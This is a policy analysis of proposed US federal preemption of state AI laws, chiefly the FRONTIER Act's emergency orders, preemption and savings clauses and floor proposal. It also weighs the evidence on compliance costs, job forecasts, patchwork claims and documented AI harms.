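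Violations of the reporting and framework rules would cost up to $1 million each, with each day counted separately, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general who signed up could also bring these cases. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, a state's existing case would go on hold, and states could not file new ones while the federal case lasted. An administration that wanted to go easy on a company could use this rule to delay state cases against it.

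### Emergency orders

Section 8 would explicitly authorize the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model. No statute did so in June, when the department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The order could stop a company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further.

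A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps if the danger was too imminent. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Anyone who broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

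This procedure would be much clearer than the one Anthropic faced, but not necessarily faster. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, so one provisional order could have covered the whole episode without a judge considering whether the evidence was good enough.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would seem to rule out another improvised letter only if the restriction were based on such a risk. The Commerce Department never explained its security concern in the letter to Anthropic, and a future secretary could use export controls again by citing a national security problem short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

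### Section 9(b) and the savings clauses

The preemption clause, section 9(b), is narrower than the one in the June draft. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" involving disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

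Section 9(c) is a savings clause that leaves four kinds of state law alone:

- **General laws** that do not target AI developers, such as the ordinary law of negligence.
- **Rules on using AI**, such as a requirement that landlords tell applicants about screening software, as long as they do not impose duties on developers for building, testing or releasing models.
- **Laws protecting minors** from harm by AI systems, including rules on sexual content, self-harm and age checks.
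- **States' own buying and use of AI.**

The clause would preempt only parts of some laws. Utah's failed transparency bill would have made frontier developers publish plans for both public safety and child protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could probably require the child protection plan but not the public safety plan. California's law on training data, which the June draft would have preempted, would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

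California's duty to publish a safety framework falls within the first of the three areas. For a "large" developer, the federal duty would replace it. The company in the example has spent $800 million on AI in three years, which is $200 million too little to count as large, so federal law would not require it to publish a framework. California could not require one either, because section 9(b) protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whether or not the federal framework duty covers them. The company would have only the duties of the lowest tier. The June draft, which used a revenue threshold, would have kept the company under a framework duty.

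The Under Secretary could widen this gap by raising the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models, and states could not impose their own disclosure rules in the meantime.

The bill would also give large developers a year after it became law to publish their frameworks, while section 9 contains no delay. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could lose its power to enforce its own framework duty that day, and the federal duty would not apply until March 1, 2028. The largest developers would probably leave their frameworks online, since they published them before any law required it. But for that year, neither government could penalize a company for ignoring its framework.

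The bill does not define "new," which adds another uncertainty. The word could mean obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, in which case SB 53 would survive. The sponsors clearly meant something else, and the ban on states "enforcing" such laws suggests that the bill covers existing ones too. "New" could also mean different from the federal rules. The Supreme Court has let states keep requirements that match federal ones under two statutes with comparable wording, so a state might argue that it can keep enforcing an identical duty.

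Section 9(b) may also leave room for stricter laws than the ones it displaces. It covers disclosure, auditing and reporting rules, so it would not obviously stop a state from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, a provision New York dropped from its RAISE Act. States might then, oddly, be able to forbid a model even though they could not ask to see its developer's safety plan. A developer would probably argue that such a ban was an obstacle to the federal system, and a court would have to decide the question under conflict preemption.

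### The reaction to the narrower bill

The rewrite won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill after its sponsors limited the preemption to catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules also address, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The example shows that this description is accurate about the subjects the clause covers, but not about the companies. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but asked for further improvements.

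Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the outside assessments but still objected to preemption. The group also criticized the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. The new bill lets members of the public report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that an employee could use that channel but that the bill would not protect them from being fired. State law would reduce this problem a little, because whistleblower protections are not among the three preempted areas and California's would probably stay in force.

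The same post called it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive court review. The risk is real because AI companies are already challenging disclosure laws under the First Amendment. If a court struck down the federal duty to publish frameworks but left section 9 in force, neither federal nor state law would require companies to publish them. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that revives the state laws if the federal duty is struck down.

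Another weakness is that the new bill does little to set up the office that would run the system. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than its usual salaries, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong. The new bill creates the Under Secretary in a definition and provides no comparable budget. Yet that official would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, then license assessors and review incident reports. The largest developers would not need an assessor until a year after the first assessor is licensed, so a slow or understaffed office could delay this requirement, the bill's strongest safeguard, indefinitely while the preemption continued.

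Opponents of preemption got a narrower clause in the July bill than in the June draft, but it has no end date. The June draft limited preemption to three years, after which Congress would have had to reconsider it.

The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Other AI bills moved faster. One from the House Science Committee (2026) would give a federal AI center a director and assign it security work. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

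### Trahan proposes a floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a new summary of the bill. In the summary, section 9(b) becomes "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws more protective than the federal act. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

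A floor would remove the gap in the example. The federal bill asks the company for no framework and California does, so California's rule protects the public more and should stand. But a floor would displace more of the existing state laws than its name suggests, because the July bill is often as strict as they are or stricter. If Trahan keeps its other terms, the comparison looks like this:

| State rule | July version of the FRONTIER Act | Is the state rule more protective? |
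|---|---|---|
| California: published framework if revenue is above $500 million | Published framework, with minimum contents, if AI spending is at least $1 billion over three years | Yes for a company below the federal threshold; probably not for one above it |
| California: report incidents within 15 days | 72 hours | No |
| New York: report incidents within 72 hours | 72 hours | The deadline is the same |
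| New York: $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | No |
| Illinois: yearly outside audit of compliance | Yearly outside audit of compliance | About the same |

The main benefit of a floor to the states would be the freedom to pass stricter laws later. That freedom is also why a floor would give the industry much less than the July bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte had said the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork, according to his office. With a floor, developers would face a national minimum and possibly several stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, would accept that. In the spring, CCIA had asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, saying it risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

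### Who decides what is "more protective"

Published accounts of Trahan's proposal do not specify who would compare the laws. Who does so could matter as much as the word "floor", because the same California duty can be stricter for one company and weaker for another, as the table shows.

If Congress does not specify in the statute whether it displaces a state rule, judges will decide. A company could sue California's attorney general, or wait for a penalty and then argue that federal law displaces the state rule. Judges have no stake in the policy, but their rulings might take years and could differ from one part of the country to another. Until a court ruled, a cautious company would have to follow both federal and state law.

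Congress could instead let the Under Secretary decide. Under the federal statute on electronic payments, a federal agency determines whether a state rule gives consumers greater protection, and banks can rely on that determination. A decision by the Under Secretary would be quicker and would apply nationwide. But the Under Secretary would work for the Commerce Department, which Trump had told in 2025 to list "onerous" state AI laws. An official under the same president might find very few of those laws more protective.

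A third model comes from the Clean Air Act. California first decides whether its car emission standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency must approve them unless it finds one of a few specific faults. But approval gives the state little security. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several of these approvals, and California sued to restore them.

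Whoever decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one will need a test. Comparing the laws as a whole would let a state keep a weak rule because another of its rules is strong. Comparing them provision by provision would be more precise, but companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal duties. The federal medical privacy rules offer a useful precedent. They define a "more stringent" state law with a list of examples, such as a law that gives patients greater access to their own records. An AI statute could say that a shorter deadline, a lower size threshold or an additional audit counts as more protective.

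Even a good list would leave hard cases. If New York required developers to publish full details of how they protect their model weights, outsiders could check the precautions more easily, but thieves could also use the details to plan an attack. The state might sincerely consider the rule more protective while the federal government considered it dangerous. Congress could reduce such disputes by presuming that a state rule stands unless a company shows that the rule increases the risk or makes it impossible to comply with the federal act. Without that presumption, states would have to defend each law in court, an objection that helped defeat Blackburn's compromise with Cruz in 2025.

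### The next Congress and the veto

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and H.R. 9925 expires with it unless both houses pass it first. Republicans control both houses until then, so supporters of stronger preemption have little time to try again. One option is to add it to the annual defense bill, but a 2025 attempt to do so failed despite the president's support. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast already described the industry as taking its campaign into the new Congress "after a run of setbacks".

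From January, Democrats can bring a bill setting a federal floor to a vote in both houses. Even if enough Republican senators helped them pass it, Trump could veto it, and he would have reason to, because a floor would protect the stricter state laws that his December order set out to remove. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

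Trump might still sign a bill with a floor if it gave him something else he wanted. The emergency powers in section 8 would give the Commerce Department's authority over dangerous models a much stronger legal basis than export controls do. But the same section would limit what he can do outside it, and his administration has so far preferred to keep its rules for frontier models secret.

Democrats have little reason to offer Trump a ceiling instead. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws stay in force, which suits opponents of preemption better than it suits the industry. But a stalemate would also leave the safety groups without the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments and emergency orders, which no state law contains. The company in the example would still have to publish its framework in California, but no one would be required to assess whether the framework was any good.

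## The arguments about innovation and safety, and the evidence for them

Advocates on both sides of the preemption debate make claims about questions that evidence could in principle settle, such as how much differing state laws cost companies and whether they prevent harm. Colorado's 2024 act, which the industry has attacked more than almost any other state AI law, never took effect, so nobody could measure its costs or benefits. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Most of the available figures are therefore forecasts, and some are based on other countries' rules.

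### Counting the laws

In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that 50 states were going in 50 different directions and cited 1,200 bills, as Hayden recounts in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. But most bills fail. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 99 in 2024.

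Most of the 144 laws place no duties on companies that build or use AI. Sixty-seven restrict deepfakes, mainly by penalizing people who make or share them. Another 22 apply only to the government's own use of AI, and 27 require nothing, such as laws that set up a study group. The remaining 28 place specific duties on private developers or deployers.

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) described the first 26 of these, before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. Twenty-one are narrow. For example, Oregon allowed only humans to use certain nursing titles, and California required food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person. The five broad ones include SB 53 and a Texas law that bans using AI to encourage self-harm or crime.

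Other trackers get different totals because they count different things. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, writes that the center counted 159 AI laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only measures likely to create direct compliance work for private companies, and lists 20 that had passed. Hayden examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers.

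So companies do not face 1,200 laws or 50 separate regimes, but the burden could still be large because one broad law can cost a company more than dozens of narrow ones. Companies that operate nationwide must also track pending bills. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites estimates that bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states enacting such laws. But ten of the other 21 states were still in session, and four legislatures, including Texas's, do not hold regular sessions in even-numbered years. He found no clear pattern by party or by how much broadband money a state could lose.

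### Where the rules differ

The patchwork argument is strongest for chatbots. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human and some response to users who talk about self-harm, but they differ on age checks and parental controls. California exempts customer service bots and video game characters. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms and has no such exemption. A game studio would therefore need to check each state's definition before it let players talk to an AI character.

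State rules can differ without conflicting. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and the Utah bill that the White House did not oppose called for an hourly reminder that they are not talking to a person. A company could satisfy both with one hourly message.

Contradictions are more plausible in hiring. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that different places may push companies toward incompatible definitions of fairness. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 30 of 100 in another. A perfectly accurate tool would select 50 and 30, so equal selection rates would require mistakes. Now suppose one state required equal selection rates, and another required that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that unqualified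 applicants do too. A tool could comply with both only if it selected qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

No such conflict has arisen between the two American examples in that paper. New York City requires employers to measure selection rates, while Colorado's original act required impact assessments without naming a measure. An employer could report several measures but would have to pay for the extra testing. Combining documents would also be harder if one supplier's résumé-reading software had a New York audit and another supplier's ranking software had only Colorado paperwork.

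The frontier laws are the weakest example of a patchwork because their main duties overlap, but they are among the laws the White House has tried hardest to stop other states from copying.

### What compliance costs a small firm

The argument about small firms is based on fixed costs. A lawyer charges about the same to interpret a law for a company with $2 million in revenue as for one with $2 billion. Small businesses cannot always leave compliance to their software suppliers, because most state laws hold the business that uses an AI tool responsible, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI legislation 2026 legislative wrap up*.

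Large companies cope more easily with differing state laws. Bryan McGowan of the accounting firm KPMG says most of them build one program around recognized standards, such as NIST's risk framework, rather than tailoring it to each state (S&P Global, *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws*, 2026).

In Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons wrote that PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up, budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations, paid more than $344,000 per project and later went out of business. They also cited a 17 percent addition to the cost of AI systems, and a simulation in which higher compliance costs turned a start-up's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss.

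None of these figures measures the cost of American state AI laws. The PerceptIn numbers come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Wu and Liu, who were the company's chief operating officer and chief executive. Their three cases were in China, a European city and Japan. The $10,000 budget was for the European project, which cost $200,000 after regulators kept asking new questions. The $344,000 is an average per project. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) confirms that the 17 percent is an estimate for the European Union's AI Act.

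The simulation, also from Wu and Liu, is arithmetic on hypothetical companies. It triples a start-up's fixed compliance costs from $200,000 to $600,000, which turns a $260,000 profit on $2 million in revenue into a $140,000 loss. The same $400,000 increase reduces the margin of a company ten times larger from 22 percent to 20 percent. The simulation shows convincingly that fixed costs hurt small firms more, but it doesn't test whether a state AI law would add $400,000 in costs.

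California's official estimates are much lower. Economists working for the state estimated that a business would need 120 hours and $6,768 to complete its first privacy risk assessment. They expected complying with new rules on automated decisions to take up to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or about $32,800. Together these costs would lower the imaginary start-up's margin from 13 percent to 11 percent.

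Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, objects that small firms would have to hire outside specialists at much higher rates. At the rates he quotes, the cost would be about $160,000, which would consume more than half of the company's profit and reduce its margin to 5 percent. However, many start-ups of this size would be exempt, because California's privacy law mainly covers businesses with large revenues or a lot of personal data.

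Rinehart's estimates for the whole economy are less reliable. He uses official figures to put the ten-year cost of the automated decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the figures he quotes are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which add up to about $2 billion to $3 billion. His totals therefore appear to be about ten times too high. He also asked three chatbots to estimate compliance hours, and two of them gave much higher figures than the state had. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no records of what companies spent.

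His general warning about official estimates is sound. He cites a federal review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Audited spending by companies that had to follow a state AI law would be better evidence than any of these forecasts.

Another common figure, nearly $16,000 a year for a small California business, includes the cost of privacy and cybersecurity rules. In the version of the rules that Rinehart examined, cybersecurity accounted for about $2 billion of the $3.4 billion first-year cost, and risk assessments and automated decisions for about $1 billion.

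### The forecasts of lost jobs

The most widely quoted job figures come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that modeled the effects of the state's 2024 act. Its results depend almost entirely on its assumptions.

| Assumption | Colorado jobs lost by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17 percent less | 328 |
| Venture capital investment grows 39.6 percent less | 764 |
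| Employers spend more on compliance in human resources | 1,480 |
| The whole technology sector grows about 40 percent less | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise 1 percent in six industries | About 40,000 |

The institute called the second scenario "more likely" than the first. It got from 764 jobs to 30,359 by applying a fall in venture funding to the growth of the state's entire technology sector. That is a large assumption, because most of the sector's output comes from established companies that do not depend on such funding. The 40,000 figure follows from an assumed 1 percent rise in costs, which the institute chose to illustrate a "minimal cost burden". It did not estimate that the act would raise costs by that much.

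In a post for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) presented this assumption as a finding, writing that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity." They calculated that a similar decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in economic output. Their own estimate, based on slower AI investment by small businesses, was a loss of 92,000 jobs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost of similar rules in Florida alone at $38 billion. Florida produces about 6 percent of national output, so the $38 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's unless the two cover very different periods or rules.

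The Common Sense Institute acknowledged that it had mostly left out effects on consumers. If the act had helped qualified people get jobs or loans that a faulty system would have denied them, those gains would not appear in the totals.

*Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article reposted by the Colorado Chamber, claims that the act helped start a "tech-exodus", citing a report by the Chamber's own foundation. Companies can change their plans because of a law that has not taken effect, but to show that this one drove them out, researchers would need to compare Colorado with similar states and rule out other causes, such as housing costs or industry-wide layoffs.

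### What privacy law can teach

The venture capital assumptions come from research on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. According to the Common Sense Institute, one study compared Europe with the United States and found that monthly venture deals in Europe fell by 17 to 26 percent and the average deal raised 34 to 40 percent less. A second study found that app developers left the market and that new entries fell by half.

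These studies measured what investors and developers did, so they are better evidence than a forecast. They make it plausible that strict rules on technology reduce investment, at least at first. But the GDPR applies to almost every organization that handles Europeans' personal data, while SB 53's main duties apply to only a few very large developers.

The GDPR is also an awkward example for an argument against a patchwork, because it replaced differing national laws with one regulation for the whole EU. If investment fell afterwards, it fell under a single regulation. The studies support the case for light rules, whether state or federal, but offer little support for moving the same rules from the states to the federal government. Most of the other cost figures have the same problem, because they estimate what regulation costs and not how much more several different laws cost than one.

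### Surveys of small businesses

Crenshaw and Richards reported that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use less AI under rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many owners are worried. It cannot show what they would do, because they were predicting their reaction to laws that most had never had to follow. Some would have had to do little to comply. Crenshaw and Richards give the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand. Colorado's original act would not have applied if the owner used AI for advertising. If the owner used AI to screen job applicants, the act would have required notices, but a business with fewer than 50 employees could usually have skipped the heaviest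 paperwork.

The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, supports a national rule. It warned of a "high risk of significant disruption" but conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", as quoted by S&P Global.

### One state's rules for the whole country

Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, told the Commerce Department in February 2026 that the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator". Crenshaw and Richards make the same argument about business generally. A company that sells nationwide will often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because maintaining separate products costs more. People in Texas then live with rules written by New York legislators they cannot vote out. This is a serious democratic objection, whatever courts decide about interstate commerce.

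How much a state's AI rule affects people in other states depends on what it requires. Companies can limit some features by location, as xAI did with Grok in Minnesota, and Ropes & Gray suggests that this may be easier for AI models than for other internet content. A change made during training is much harder to confine to one state. When California makes a company publish a safety framework, people everywhere can read it, and those outside California lose nothing except perhaps a tiny share of the cost.

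The objection that one state's rules end up governing the whole country also conflicts with the complaint about a patchwork, because if companies follow one state's rules nationwide, they have a national standard, though an undemocratic one. OpenAI has endorsed the states' similar frontier laws on roughly this basis and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Both complaints can be correct if they are about different laws. The patchwork complaint could apply to chatbot rules, which vary by state, and the other objection to frontier rules, which spread beyond the state that passed them.

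### The race with China

Supporters of preemption argue that American engineers waste time on conflicting rules while Chinese companies follow one national system. This is one of the most powerful arguments for preemption because even a modest delay could matter if the leading country gains a lasting military or economic advantage. But Richardson and Tanenblatt offer no data connecting state laws to the competition with China. They concede that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation", so their complaint is about consistency more than strictness.

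Their main example contradicts their argument, because Wu and Liu attribute PerceptIn's difficulties in China to "blurry" rules. The company had no testing standards to follow, so it spent $25,000 a month on a test site to persuade officials that its vehicles were safe.

The argument that state laws hold back American AI developers needs evidence that such a law caused a developer to delay a model or lose customers to a Chinese rival. The three state frontier laws give states no power to block a release. The federal government, by contrast, took Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days in June 2026 and delayed OpenAI's by about 12 days. Those interruptions may have been justified, but they show that a single national authority can also disrupt the release of models.

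### National security and federal expertise

The case for preemption is stronger where a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, because judging that risk may require classified information and specialists with security clearances. The National Security Agency has both, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not. A state might also publish something useful to an enemy, or take a position that undermines American negotiators.

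This is a strong argument for having the federal government test models, but a weaker one against state disclosure laws. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, and allows it to redact details to protect national security. It does not require California officials to make that decision themselves. Federal testing and published safety frameworks have existed side by side since the summer of 2026.

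Federal expertise protects people only if the government uses it. Developers join the federal review voluntarily, and the test covers hacking ability. If Congress made testing compulsory and extended it to biological weapons, the case for overriding state rules on those subjects would be much stronger.

### What would fill the gap

The main argument against preemption is that the federal government has few rules of its own to replace state laws. Ropes & Gray notes that the administration's statements about AI have not been followed by any significant federal legislation or regulation. After Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025, no American law specifically required frontier developers to explain how they managed catastrophic risk until SB 53 took effect a year later.

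Supporters of preemption reply that general laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence would still apply. Crenshaw and Richards say states should keep enforcing their own such laws. This is a good answer for familiar harms, such as a company lying about its product, but general law rarely requires a company to test a model or publish a safety plan beforehand.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on the proposal. The 2025 moratorium contained no federal duties to replace the state laws it would have blocked. The FRONTIER Act would impose stricter duties on the largest developers than the states do, but it would leave a regulatory gap for some smaller developers and during the first year.

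State legislators accept the case for uniformity within their own borders. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois, like California before it, barred its cities from regulating frontier models. But both states did so in the same laws that created statewide rules.

Opponents of state laws cite figures from Wu and Liu, but the two executives wanted more than preemption. They blamed PerceptIn's costs on the lack of a standard framework and called for an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before companies can sell them.

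### States as testing grounds

States can often legislate faster than Congress. Congress passed none of the more than 150 AI bills introduced in 2023 and 2024, according to the Common Sense Institute. If states try different rules, they can copy what works from each other, and a mistake affects one state instead of the whole country.

There is some evidence that states learn from one another's attempts to regulate AI. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators in California, New York and Michigan turned to bills that emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. California and New York passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025, and both Republican-run and Democratic-run states built on them a year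 later. Legislators also learned from Colorado. In 2025 they introduced about a dozen broad bills on businesses' use of AI, but enacted none of those on algorithmic discrimination.

So far, however, legislators have mostly learned which bills can pass. Colorado replaced its act before anyone could see whether impact assessments reduced discrimination, and SB 1047 never became law. Testing a rule would mean comparing outcomes, such as rejection rates or injuries linked to chatbots, in states with and without it. Preemption would make that comparison impossible, but even without preemption, states would have to collect the data.

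### Whether rules increase trust

Some supporters of regulation argue that it helps the industry. A hospital cannot easily tell a reliable diagnostic tool from an unreliable one, so it may buy neither. If the law requires sellers to disclose test results and pay for harm their tools cause, the seller of the reliable tool can show that it works, and the hospital takes less risk in buying it.

Buyers do have trouble judging AI products. McGowan told S&P Global that KPMG's tests had found suppliers' systems with safeguards that were "not functioning as intended". In the same article Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance company Monitaur, said early research linked spending on governance with higher revenue and profit margins. Both men sell services for managing AI risk. The link could also arise because profitable companies have more money to spend on governance.

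Buyers can get some of the same protection by contract, without a state law. The Chamber's survey suggests, contrary to the trust argument, that regulation leads to less use of AI, but its respondents were businesses that use AI, not the applicants or patients affected by it. A study of AI adoption before and after a disclosure law, with similar states for comparison, would be a fairer test of the trust argument than either.

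### "Temporary" bans and pressure on Congress

Opponents also argue that a temporary ban on state laws would make federal legislation less likely. AI companies now have a reason to accept federal requirements, because they want relief from state laws. If Congress gave them that relief first, they could oppose any federal bill and then ask for an extension when the ban ran out.

Congress has extended a temporary ban on state laws before. In 1998 it barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. This shows temporary preemption can last, though Congress may have extended the ban simply because it liked the policy, and it had no federal tax to replace the state ones.

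Events in 2026 fit the argument better. After the moratorium failed and California and New York passed frontier laws, Obernolte and Trahan wrote bills that offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. But Anthropic had revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos two months before their first draft, which gave Congress a separate reason to act. Supporters of a ban can correctly reply that an expiry date forces Congress to return to the subject. But companies lose their protection when a ban expires, so they are likely to lobby for an extension whether or not Congress has written any rules.

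### Which harms the laws would have touched

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of a documented harm that state laws address directly. Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools could prevent some images from being made, while the federal Take It Down Act would apply only after they were published. However, users can switch to tools whose developers ignore the ban.

Hayden cites the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, whose families allege in lawsuits that chatbots contributed to the deaths. California's SB 243, which took effect after both boys had died, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to give minors regular reminders. The law was written for chatbots like the Character.AI product Setzer used, but it is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot like the one Raine used. Two cases are not enough to tell whether these requirements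 would have saved either boy, or how common such deaths are. They do show that the 2025 moratorium could have blocked rules aimed at a real danger, which helps explain why later proposals made exceptions for children.

Colorado's original act was the country's broadest law against algorithmic discrimination, but it covered only some of the cases cited as evidence of the problem. Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's software disadvantaged older applicants concerns hiring, which the act covered. An applicant like him in Colorado would have had a right to reasons and an appeal. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters is one of the best-documented failures of a biased system, but the act probably would not have applied to it, because entering a shop was not among the decisions it listed.

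The frontier laws are meant to prevent disasters that have not yet happened, so the evidence on catastrophic risk concerns what models can do. Mythos showed that a model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic chose to restrict the model. SB 53, which was already in force, required the company to have a framework for such dangers but did not require the restriction.

Developers continued to release frontier models after SB 53 took effect, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. The law did not stop development in its first six months, but the releases alone do not show whether it caused any delay. Published safety frameworks do not prove that the law made companies safer either, because the leading developers had already published them voluntarily. Better evidence would be that a company kept a commitment it would otherwise have dropped, or reported an incident it would otherwise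 have hidden.
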